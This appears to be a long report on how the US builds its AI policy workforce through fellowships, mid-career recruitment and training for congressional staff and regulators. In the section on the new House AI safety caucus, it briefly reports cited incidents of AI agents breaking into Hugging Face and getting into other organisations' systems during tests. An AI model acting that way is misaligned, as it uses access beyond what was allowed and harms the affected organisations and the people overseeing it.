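The 2024 projects show what people with little experience can do. Tao Burga, who had recently finished his first degree, co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on features built into AI chips that could help enforce rules about how the chips are used. The paper covered what these features would be worth to American chipmakers. Romeo Dean, a master's student at Harvard, studied how far the major powers could monitor each other's AI development.

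RAND is a much larger research organisation that has long worked for the US government. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology succeeded two earlier centres and studies subjects such as the computing power behind AI and the security of advanced models. RAND says donors support much of the centre's research. The centre's fellowships usually last six months, but RAND can renew them for up to three years. Stipends range from $40,000 to $200,000 for US fellows, who can be anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. These fellowship details come from *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a notice on an effective altruism website with a warning that its text is AI-generated, so they deserve some caution.

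RAND's fellows must be able to obtain a security clearance, which rules out many of the foreign applicants IAPS could take as remote fellows. But RAND fellows have time to finish a substantial study and see how officials react to it. Fellows who leave IAPS or GovAI after twelve weeks may be gone before anyone in government has read their work. IAPS lets fellows apply to stay longer, and more than half of its last cohort extended by four to twelve weeks.

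### Junior posts and the route from memo to law

Some newcomers go straight into a junior job at a think tank. Research assistants at places such as CSET or the Center for Strategic and International Studies typically gather data, check facts, draft parts of reports and help run events. They learn to trace a number to its source and judge whether it supports the claim a senior colleague wants to make. They also learn how to cut forty pages to two and which officials and aides work on a subject.

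RAND advertises posts at several levels. Its *AI Policy Research Associate* offered a fixed-term job contributing to research, technical work and advice for decision-makers, paying $47,000 to $156,000 a year. Its *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offered $110,900 to $183,300, also for a fixed term. RAND says residents follow AI law and policy in the United States and abroad, write briefs, and present their findings to specialists and non-specialists. The listing gives a doctorate or professional degree as the education level, so the residency is not a beginner's job, despite its title.

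A think-tank memo can reach Congress in several ways. Its author may brief the aides who handle the subject, or an aide preparing for a hearing may find the memo and call with questions. If the committee wants a witness, the think tank will usually send someone senior, and a junior researcher helps write the testimony and prepare answers to likely questions. An office that likes a recommendation can ask Congress's drafting lawyers to turn it into bill text, then send the draft to outside experts for comments. At every step, aides decide what to use, often at short notice.

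Researchers therefore look for decisions that officials already have to make. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Department of Labor to improve how it measures AI's effects on work, and Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher, wrote a paper on how the department could do this. Chris Covino, a 2024 IAPS fellow who had been policy director for cybersecurity in the Los Angeles mayor's office, similarly prepared recommendations for a guidance document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for the Secure AI Act, a Senate bill.

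It's much harder to show what the research led to. IAPS reports Covino's recommendations but not whether the agency or the senators adopted any of them. GovAI says it discussed both labour statistics and data-centre costs with US policymakers, without naming a decision that changed as a result. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, another job advertisement, claims that the White House and the British and EU governments have used the centre's research, but doesn't say which research or for what. These claims are plausible, but they come from organisations that benefit from making them, and they don't show how much of the useful work newcomers did.

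### Who supervises the newcomers

This kind of training depends on experienced researchers, and its own supporters say the field lacks them. GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025 and trained up to 81 fellows, or nearly five for every researcher. To support that many fellows, it borrows supervisors from its wider network and employs research managers, who coach fellows and keep their projects moving. Each manager in Washington looks after about ten fellows.

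Senior researchers who supervise fellows have less time for their own work. This is worthwhile if the fellow's paper is useful or the fellow goes on to do good research for years. Otherwise, the programme has slowed down the few people who could already do the job. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026 while enlarging its research team by 25 to 50%, so the ratio of fellows to researchers should not get worse if it manages to hire. But it ran the London and Washington summer cohorts at the same time, which concentrates the demand on supervisors in a few months.

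Former fellows can fill some of the gap. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and hidden loyalties as an IAPS fellow, then became a researcher there. He now also supervises fellows at MATS, a separate research training programme. His profile, *Dave Banerjee*, proposes projects on how Congress could oversee an executive branch that uses AI to work faster. IAPS took its first fellows in 2024, so he was a fellow at most about two years before becoming a supervisor. Training supervisors this fast can help the field expand quickly, but newcomers will often learn from people only slightly ahead of them, very few of whom will have seen a law through from draft to enforcement.

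### Whether research prepares people for government

GovAI looks for clear writing, sound reasoning, relevant expertise and good judgement about which questions deserve attention. An aide needs all of these and also political sense. Shorr heard a supervisor complain that TechCongress fellows lacked political sense, even though they worked in Congress. Three months of writing reports at a think tank gives a newcomer even less chance to develop it.

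According to plans IAPS published soon after its 2024 fellowship, none of the twelve fellows went straight into a new government job. Covino and one other already advised governments, and one hoped to work on British AI policy, but most of the rest went to nonprofits, companies or further study. The group is small and the plans are early, and IAPS says that later alumni have joined governments. Still, people who train in research organisations make their contacts there, and those organisations are the first to see their ability.

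The programmes have started to offer more practical training. GovAI sends some of its research scholars on secondment to the British technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit, goes further with its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Each fellow meets decision-makers and builds a coalition to try to get one policy idea adopted. The post is part-time and pays only $5,000, so it suits people who already have a job.

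Supporters can also reply that not everyone needs to work in government, since one good researcher can help dozens of congressional offices. This is a fair defence of training researchers, but a weaker answer to the shortage of expert government staff that Garfinkel describes.

### More applicants than places

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, or about 220 for each of its 81 fellows. In 2024 it received 9,700, or about 270 per place. The ratio fell because GovAI increased its places slightly faster than applications grew. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* drew more than 800 applications for nine places, or about 90 per place, though its fellows report and comment on technology policy rather than train for policy jobs.

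These ratios exaggerate the number of serious candidates. One person can apply to several cohorts, and language models have made applications much quicker to write. Many applicants may have little idea what the work involves. Plenty of people want to enter the field, but the ratios don't measure how many of them could do the job.

Vacancies are harder to count than applications. GovAI's plan to enlarge its research team by 25 to 50% in 2026 implies roughly four to eight new posts, and it also hoped to host 18 to 20 research scholars. Horizon planned to place 35 people in 2026 and TechCongress placed 15. The potential candidates for these openings include about 100 GovAI fellows, 28 IAPS fellows and the graduates of BlueDot's courses, who number more than 5,000 since 2022 across all its subjects. Many BlueDot students already have jobs and aren't looking for new ones, and fellows can also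 apply to companies, agencies and other think tanks. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. That would be a good result in such a crowded field, but the other 40% or so are studying, in temporary posts or working on something else.

The surplus applicants also seem to have the wrong skills. GovAI says that some of the hardest roles to fill are in operations, communications, research management, programme management and policy engagement. So a field can turn away thousands of would-be researchers while its organisations struggle to hire research managers. The applied track is meant to correct this, and GovAI prefers applicants for it who have already done such work in another field.

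GovAI also thinks there are too few organisations for the work that needs doing. It now offers would-be founders a one-year salaried post, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. Former participants in its programmes have already founded a company that builds safety tests for AI developers and a nonprofit that convenes international talks on AI safety. More founders would create more jobs for graduates of courses and fellowships, but those jobs would be in nonprofits and companies. New posts in Congress and the agencies depend on public budgets, which GovAI and its funders don't control.

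## The case for recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals

GovAI finds policy engagement one of the hardest jobs to fill, yet many people in Washington have done it for ten or twenty years. Some people who want a larger AI policy workforce would recruit these professionals first. A former Pentagon official, an administrative lawyer or a committee aide already knows how agencies, courts and committees reach decisions. Supporters think such recruits can learn enough about AI in months, whereas an AI specialist may need years to gain comparable standing in government.

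Remco Zwetsloot came to a similar view while recruiting for CSET, but that was one recruiter's judgement about one think tank. The programmes that recruit experienced people don't publish comparisons of how long each kind of recruit takes to become useful.

The White House made a similar choice for a much bigger job in October 2026, when it put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Someone who first had to learn how the intelligence agencies and departments work together would have used up much of that time, though the appointment is not evidence that an insider will write a better report.

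### What each group brings

National security officials know how to get government departments to agree. For example, the Commerce Department writes the rules on chip exports, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also help decide which sales to allow. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, negotiate a common position or send the disagreement up to more senior officials. Officials call this the interagency process. A technically excellent proposal can fail at this stage because its author never spoke to the department that would have to enforce it.

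From 2021 to 2025, Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology competition with China at the NSC and led the development of policy on export controls and investment restrictions, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He had already worked at Brookings and CSET and written speeches for a defence secretary, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). None of these jobs was in engineering. Many officials like him also have a current or past security clearance, so an agency can put them to work sooner.

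Lawyers turn policy goals into rules that courts will enforce. Suppose Congress wants the developers of advanced AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities. Someone has to define an advanced model so that the law covers next year's systems but not every university project, choose an agency to enforce it, and decide what happens to a company that refuses. The agency must normally publish a draft of its detailed rules, consider public comments and explain its choices. A court can throw out a rule that skips these steps or goes beyond the statute. Careful drafting has mattered more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Lawyers also work on liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm and whether the victim has to prove that the developer was careless.

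Former legislative staff know when a bill can advance, and they know people who will take their calls. Most bills never reach a vote, so an experienced aide looks for a larger bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, and knows who must agree to adding a provision. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, a director at IAPS who mentors its fellows, held policy and legal jobs in the Senate, a US attorney's office and the White House before she advised companies such as Uber.

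AI companies pay for this kind of knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired three professionals with Republican and Democratic ties for its state policy work in September 2026. One of them, Jessica Schumer, had been chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and had most recently worked for Amazon. She is also the daughter of the Senate minority leader, and a fellowship cannot provide that kind of connection.

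### IAPS's senior fellows

Yvette Bourcicot, one of the ten senior fellows in IAPS's 2026 cohort, was the Army's principal deputy assistant secretary for manpower and reserve affairs, where she led teams developing personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. She is an Air Force veteran with a law degree, and had previously worked on civil rights and platform rules at Facebook, Airbnb and Match Group. Before that, she co-wrote the Defense Department's first framework for governing weapons that use AI and represented the United States in weapons talks at the United Nations.

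At IAPS, Bourcicot worked with The Future Society on putting state AI safety laws into practice. She also brought senior people together to develop tools and policy for verification (checking that someone is following agreed rules on AI). This work suits a lawyer and negotiator. But she had been writing rules for military AI years earlier, so her success would be weak evidence of how quickly a complete beginner can learn the subject.

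Most of the other senior fellows also already had experience with AI. Ben Carroll works at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Gabriela Ramos led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. Michelle Parker, a former American diplomat, directs AI strategy for a network of more than 60 humanitarian organisations. Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot, had already built AI tools to help the military decide more quickly what equipment it needs.

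Five of the ten had worked for the US armed forces or US security and foreign-policy agencies. Only Bourcicot's profile mentions a law degree, and none mentions a job on congressional staff. The group is therefore much better evidence about recruiting security officials than about recruiting lawyers or policy professionals.

IAPS doesn't expect technical expertise. It looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding AI's possible consequences, and tests applicants with a written task and interviews. Its applied track is meant partly for people who have worked in government, grantmaking or operations and want to apply those skills to AI policy.

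### Other ways in

Horizon opened its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in July 2026 for people who can be useful in an executive-branch office from their first day. It sought expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and US–China policy, and encouraged former government employees to apply, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), a copy of the call for applicants. But the ordinary track typically requires only two to six years of relevant work, so many recruits could still be in their twenties.

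Horizon's Career Accelerator suits people who can't leave their jobs yet. Training takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks, and the rest of the nine-month programme usually takes less than two hours a week. Besides engineers and academics, Horizon wants experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI. It also offers them advice on security clearances.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recruits lawyers. Its *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* offered ten weeks of research on US law and policy, EU law or more speculative legal questions. LawAI has taken students, professionals changing fields and law professors. Opportunity Desk (2025) reports that LawAI's alumni have gone to the Commerce Department, AI companies, universities and think tanks, including LawAI itself, but gives no numbers.

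LawAI also runs the *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, a four-day gathering for students, professionals and academics. It has created a fellowship for people who want to become American law professors and write about the law of highly advanced AI, according to HeySuccess' *Law & AI Academic Fellowship*. The fellowship could supply teachers for future government lawyers, but it won't help an agency that needs a rule drafted this year.

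### What a mid-career move costs

For someone with a salary, a mortgage and perhaps a family outside Washington, the cost of changing field depends on how long the transition lasts and who pays for it. Current terms vary widely. The table's figure for the LawAI stipend is from LawAI, and the length of Horizon's rapid-response posts is from fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

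| Programme | Typical experience | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS senior fellowship, spring 2027 | No fixed minimum | Three months, usually full-time | $24,000, plus $3,000 for those based in Washington or London |
| Horizon senior fellowship, 2027 | 12 or more years | One year, possibly two | $190,000 or more a year |
| Horizon rapid response, fellow | Two to six or more years | One year | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
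| Horizon rapid response, senior fellow | 10 to 15 or more years | One year | From $250,000 |
| LawAI summer fellowship in the US | Law students to professors | About ten weeks, full-time | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving to Washington |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Any | Nine months, part-time | Grants of up to $100,000, on application |

IAPS's senior stipend, up from $22,000 in 2026, is about half of what a Horizon senior fellow earns in three months, and fellows have to find a job afterwards. The short fellowship therefore suits people who have savings, a gap between posts or an employer willing to give them a summer off. IAPS lists several of its 2026 senior fellows with current jobs, including an associate professor and a serving Marine, and they may have been adding to their careers rather than changing them. IAPS allows some exceptional candidates to work part-time.

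Lawyers face a similar problem. LawAI's summer fellowship runs from 14 June to 20 August, which fits a professor's calendar much better than a law firm's. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* had more flexible dates but still required at least eight consecutive weeks of full-time work. A practising lawyer with clients or an upcoming trial would find it difficult to do either.

The Career Accelerator's grants are meant to cover such gaps. They can fund unpaid or badly paid policy work, courses, conferences and a move to Washington for a specific opportunity. Horizon says it would welcome applications from mid-career professionals who need support for a transition of three to twelve months. Applicants don't need a job offer to apply.

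The $100,000 figure is a maximum, and the usual grant seems to be far smaller. Horizon had approved 15 grants when it advertised for someone to run the programme in early 2026 (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*). In a longer version of the advertisement, Horizon reported about $400,000 in total grants and more than 60 participants in the first two cohorts. If both versions describe the same grants, the average was about $27,000, and at most a quarter of participants received one. The average grant would replace about seven weeks' pay for a lawyer earning $200,000 a year. Horizon wants to distribute more than $1 million a year among 100 to 150 participants, so most of them will still have to pay for their own transition.

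Experienced recruits also lose rank. IAPS gives all its fellows weekly coaching on project management, which may feel strange to someone who used to lead teams. Horizon tries to avoid this loss of rank by placing its senior fellows in jobs where they can lead a line of work or advise senior decision-makers.

The most senior people can avoid most of these drawbacks because they can advise an AI company without leaving their existing work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an advisory council on national security and the public sector. Its first members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, both of whom have other positions. But a government that needs a rule drafted can't rely on an occasional adviser to do it.

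### How much technical knowledge is enough

Some programmes are designed to teach busy professionals the essentials in a few evenings or lunch breaks a month. The Foundation for American Innovation, a partner in the AI Policy Leadership Network alongside the Center for a New American Security, runs the eight-week *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for conservative policy professionals. The course takes two to three hours a week, or 16 to 24 hours in all, plus a weekend retreat, and requires no technical background.

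Other programmes give people with security experience more practice. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security research organisation, has a fellowship for people with roughly ten or more years' experience. It combines an online bootcamp with three modules in Washington, two scenario exercises and a final game, according to MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) found that even nuclear policy specialists increasingly have to discuss AI without having seen much of how people build, test and deploy it. It started a programme for mid-career practitioners with $400,000 from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. More than 100 people applied, and those it chose include people who brief generals on nuclear weapons, according to IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*. This suggests that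 officials can reach very responsible positions without much knowledge of how AI is developed and used.

How much technical knowledge someone needs depends on the task. An experienced official could probably work out which agency should receive reports of AI accidents after a short course and a few conversations with engineers. Setting a limit on chip exports is harder. The American controls of October 2022 covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections, which kept much of the computing power and fell outside the rules. The Commerce Department rewrote the rules a year later. The officials who wrote the first version knew the interagency process very well, but they still chose the wrong measure.

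They may have had good technical advice and decided to accept the risk, so the episode doesn't prove that they knew too little. It does show that officials doing this kind of work need to ask how a company would get around the rule and recognise when an engineer's answer is inadequate, though they don't need to know how to design a chip. Twenty hours of discussion might teach them to ask the question, but judging the answer probably takes a technical colleague in the same office, which is why Horizon wants both engineers and policy specialists in its rapid-response cohort.

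### Assumptions from an old field

Experienced people also bring ideas about what works. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer after leading the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He co-led a 2025 study that helped inform legislation and co-chaired a bipartisan task force on nuclear proliferation, which some AI leaders treat as a model for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

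The nuclear comparison can help or mislead. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, so a nuclear expert who tried to count models would achieve little. An expert looking for the closest equivalent to uranium might focus instead on large data centres and their chips, which are much harder to hide. Experience in other fields can mislead too. Officials who have spent years on competition with China may treat every question as part of a technology race and undervalue an agreement that both countries would keep. A lawyer used to compensation claims may forget that courts cannot undo a catastrophe.

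These worries are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. AI researchers have professional habits too, and a mixed team is more likely to notice either group's habits.

Experience can also lose its value when the government changes. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's special adviser on AI, helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Someone recruited for knowing that rule in detail would have needed to learn a new one, whereas knowledge of how departments write and challenge rules stays useful for longer.

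### Where former officials went after 2025

The change of administration in January 2025 put many experienced officials on the job market at once. By August 2026, more than 100 former senior Biden officials had joined the AI industry, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, and Chhabra heads its national security policy. Benjamin Merkel was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and then became a legislative analyst at Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast.

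The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes these moves, defines the AI industry broadly enough to include defence contractors, lobbyists and investment firms. It also doesn't say how many senior officials left in total, so its count can't show what share went to AI companies. Still, the hiring supports part of the case for experienced recruits, because OpenAI and Anthropic want people who understand government even though they already employ plenty who understand AI.

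Some former officials work on AI policy outside AI companies. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026 to develop a centre-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Mark Beall, the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, now handles relations with Congress and the executive branch for the AI Policy Network, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. Two of IAPS's senior fellows, Parker and Kristina Kempkey, used to work for USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. IAPS doesn't say when or why they left.

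It is harder to tell whether mid-career recruits stay in AI policy, because the programmes are new. Horizon launched the Career Accelerator in April 2025, and Bourcicot's cohort was due to finish in August 2026. IAPS names no later job for her. The individual careers suggest that experienced people often keep working on AI policy but change employers, and that companies compete strongly to hire them.

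A government permanently loses someone who leaves for a company only if they can't come back. Chhabra had already moved between think tanks and government before he joined Anthropic, and Horizon's rapid-response programme is designed partly for former officials. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement, because it expects them to favour their former employers. By the group's count, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, so the concern about influence is serious. But a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know both how a rule gets through the departments and how an AI company would respond to it.

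## The case for teaching legislators, staff and regulators already in office

Placed technologists, trained newcomers and former Pentagon officials can advise members of Congress but cannot vote. Some people would therefore start by teaching the legislators, aides and regulators already in their jobs. This teaching doesn't have to wait for a vacancy, and they can use what they learn in their current work. Stanford's course for congressional aides takes three days, while new TechCongress fellows spend three weeks in orientation before they start looking for a congressional office to work in.

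Stanford HAI (2023) justified its course by arguing that Congress has to understand AI to regulate it well. House Speaker Mike Johnson drew a different conclusion from Congress's lack of expertise. He told CNN in September 2026 that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules and that regulation had to be a partnership with the companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Even if developers know more, a legislator who doesn't understand AI can't tell whether a rule proposed by a company is good policy or just convenient for the company.

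### How information reaches a member

Members of Congress rarely have time for a course. They learn about most subjects from their staff, who have many to cover. For example, Sydney Hess, an aide to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona who attended Stanford's AI course in August 2026, handles AI alongside space, banking, public safety, immigration and government spending (Stanford HAI, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

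Aides usually pass on what they know in short memos before a hearing or a vote. Committees also arrange briefings, where experts or officials explain a subject to members and staff less formally than at a hearing. Party organisations circulate information too. Zach Vega, who covers AI for the Senate Republican Policy Committee, for example, writes a weekly update for other Senate staff. Members with a shared interest form caucuses, voluntary groups that can hold briefings and support bills but cannot amend them or send them to a vote.

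Teaching can help at any of these points, but it is probably best aimed at the aide. A member who hears a lecture in March may have forgotten it by a vote in November. The aide writing the memo can check the notes or call the lecturer, and someone in Vega's position can pass a lesson on to many offices at once. However, the member, who makes the decision, then gets only a much shorter, second-hand version of the lesson.

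### Three days at Stanford and twelve weeks at GovAI

Stanford has run its Congressional Boot Camp on AI every summer since 2022. The 2026 programme had 15 sessions totalling about 15.5 hours, plus visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory and a speaker event each evening. The subjects included data, chips, safety, health care, schools, energy, law and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Each subject got an hour, except national security, which got 90 minutes.

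LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) counted 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The boot camp's 2026 booklet lists 24, of whom 19 worked for individual members, so the course reached fewer than 4% of the 535 members' offices. That is almost twice as many personal offices as TechCongress reached that year, but the boot camp lasts three days, compared with ten months or more for TechCongress.

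Ten of the 24 participant biographies describe AI as part of the person's policy work. Will Burns had helped draft and negotiate the final report of the House's bipartisan AI task force for its chairman, Representative Jay Obernolte. Joel Burke, the former TechCongress fellow, now runs AI policy for Senator Mike Rounds. For people with this experience, three days at Stanford is a chance to catch up and to meet researchers they can call later. The same sessions also had to serve an aide who handles health policy for an Ohio Republican and may have needed the basics.

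GovAI, better known for its research fellowships, also teaches officials. The GovAI U.S. AI Policy Program ran from September to December 2026 and took five hours a week, or 60 hours in total, almost four times the length of Stanford's sessions. Participants first study how developers build general-purpose AI and the energy, chips and data centres they need. They then cover AI's effects on growth and national security, the rules companies set for themselves, foreign regulation, and proposals in Congress and the states. Each week they can question a guest. Past guests include White House science staff, former employees of leading AI companies and people who helped to draft state and federal AI policy.

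GovAI admits congressional and executive-branch staff, including interns and military personnel, as well as think-tank researchers. Applicants needn't work on AI yet, but they should want a career in technology or national security policy, so the programme is partly a way into the field for people who already work in government. Participants who want to list it on a résumé must attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an interview-style exam.

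Imperial College London teaches officials through projects. According to Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice*, twenty senior British civil servants spent nine months on its 2025 fellowship, which included four in-person sessions and mentoring from academics. One project examined how language models could help government summarise research, and another considered how AI would affect the civil service workforce. Officials who work on their own department's problems have good reason to remember what they learn. But most of these projects were about how government should use AI, and an official could become very good at that without learning much about how to decide what companies may build.

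### Training required by law

The same distinction matters for the courses that legislatures have made compulsory. The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act, is mainly for purchasing staff. It requires the White House budget office to provide AI training at least once a year for agency employees who manage programmes, develop and test systems, award contracts, run logistics or estimate costs. Agency heads can add other staff. The law doesn't cover Congress, the Defense Department or the agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

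The course has to explain how AI works, how it could benefit the government, what risks it poses (the Act mentions discrimination and privacy), how to reduce them, and where the technology is heading. The budget office must update it at least every two years, and the requirement expires in October 2032. Training buyers can modestly influence AI policy. A contracting officer who knows what to ask for can insist on seeing test results before an agency pays for a system, and a company that wants the contract has to produce them.

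The General Services Administration (GSA), which ran the 2024 series with the budget office, reported more than 14,000 registrations from nearly 200 government organisations for 21 sessions over eight weeks. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) describes separate tracks for buyers, for leaders and policy staff, and for technical staff. Stanford, Princeton and George Washington University's law school designed and taught the tracks. Stanford HAI had co-sponsored an earlier series, described in *AI training* on a federal website.

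Congress has not yet extended the Act. Representatives Nancy Mace, a Republican, and Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2023 to open the training to more employees. Mace reintroduced it in June 2025 as the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would add supervisors, managers and frontline data and technology staff (FedScoop, 2025). In September 2026 the bill was still in a House committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 3775 (119th) Legislative Design*), and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Agencies can already admit other staff, so the delay matters less than it otherwise would. GSA also now offers federal employees a free course on AI agents, *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*.

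Texas also requires training for elected officials. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to artificial intelligence training programs*, in force since September 2025, requires the elected and appointed officers of state agencies to take a certified AI course every year. The same rule applies to state and local employees, and to local officials, who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. A local government that breaks the rule may have to repay a state criminal justice grant and lose access to new ones for two years. The course need only be as long as the state's cybersecurity training. It covers how people can use AI in their own jobs, but it doesn't have to cover whether the state should regulate AI companies.

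### The House AI caucus

Members of the House have recently tried to organise some teaching for themselves. On 19 November 2026, George Whitesides (Democrat), Don Beyer (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) describes it as the first in Congress to concentrate on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. The announcement cites an incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and three cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

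Two of the caucus's five tasks amount to teaching. After a serious incident, it plans to bring in AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff. Between incidents, it will keep offices informed and put them in touch with outside experts. Its other three tasks are to develop and endorse bills, campaign publicly for AI safety, and give members who don't sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute to policy.

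The incident briefings could overcome the main weakness of a summer course, its timing. Members are likely to pay attention in the week when reporters are asking them about an attack, and they could use a good explanation in a hearing two days later. It is too early to judge whether the caucus will manage to brief members that quickly. House rules give a caucus no budget or staff of its own, so members' existing aides will have to arrange the briefings alongside their other work.

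The caucus also has to reach beyond its membership. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. The three co-chairs, whom the announcement lists separately, bring the total to 29, including eight Republicans. That is about 7% of the House. These members volunteered because they already took the subject seriously, so most of those who know least about it are presumably in the other 93%.

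### What is known about effects

The organisers of AI courses for officials publish attendance, satisfaction and descriptions of projects. They have not published evidence that officials knew more afterwards, used better evidence or voted differently. GSA reported an average satisfaction rating of 92% for its 2024 series, but satisfaction doesn't show that people learned anything, and the figure of 14,000 registrations may overstate attendance. The AI Training Act requires only that the budget office measure participation and collect feedback. Texas has each agency and local government verify that people completed the course.

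Eleven House members had someone from their personal office at the Stanford course in August 2026, and six of them were founding members of the caucus in November, compared with one in 15 members of the House as a whole. Members' existing interest in AI can explain both why they sent staff and why they joined the caucus. Obernolte had chaired the AI task force before his aide went to Stanford, and other interested members were probably more likely to send someone too.

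Better evidence comes from child and family policy, where researchers at Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Its staff first find out what research a legislative office needs, prepare a network of researchers to respond quickly, and then help the two sides keep working together (Green, Crowley and Scott, 2019, in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). In a pilot that began in 2016, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and other help.

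The team then ran a randomised trial in Congress. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the scheme increased the use of research in legislation, and describes this as the first experimental proof that any intervention does this. To measure such effects, the same group surveyed 80 congressional staff about how they used and valued research, and worked on a method for coding the text of bills (Long, Green and colleagues, 2020, in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*).

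This result is encouraging, but the people who designed the scheme also evaluated it, and a bill that draws on research may still be a bad bill. The scheme also differs from a course, because the offices asked for help with problems they were already working on. If the result carries over to AI at all, it supports the caucus's plan to connect offices with experts more than it supports three days of lectures.

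Interviews with California legislators about health policy support the same conclusion. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, those interviewed unanimously thought that independent research agencies, like the one that reviews the state's health insurance bills, were the most effective and practical way to get more evidence into lawmaking. They also liked the idea of workshops and seminars with universities, partly because better academic contacts would make them less dependent on lobbyists. These preferences don't prove what works, but an agency can answer questions about a bill as they come up, whereas people planning a course have to predict those questions months in advance.

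AI courses could produce better evidence of their effects without much trouble. GovAI already examines its participants, so it could give the same exam in the first week and publish both sets of scores. A course with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and later compare memos written by those who got in and those who didn't. Trials with elected officials are also possible. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports one on how state legislators use research in public statements. British government evaluators advised Imperial's fellows to record a baseline before introducing an AI tool and to use random assignment where they can, and Imperial could do the same when evaluating its fellowship.

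### Turnover, shallow learning and stalled bills

Training an aide does little for Congress if the aide soon leaves. The Stanford biographies suggest that some of the knowledge stays, because aides often move from one member to another. Eric Henshall, for instance, worked for Representative Anna Eshoo for eight years before joining Sam Liccardo in January 2025. But the biographies cover only people who were still in Congress, so they can't show how many trained aides have left. Agencies lost staff on a much larger scale in 2025. Course providers will have to keep repeating the courses just to maintain the number of trained officials.

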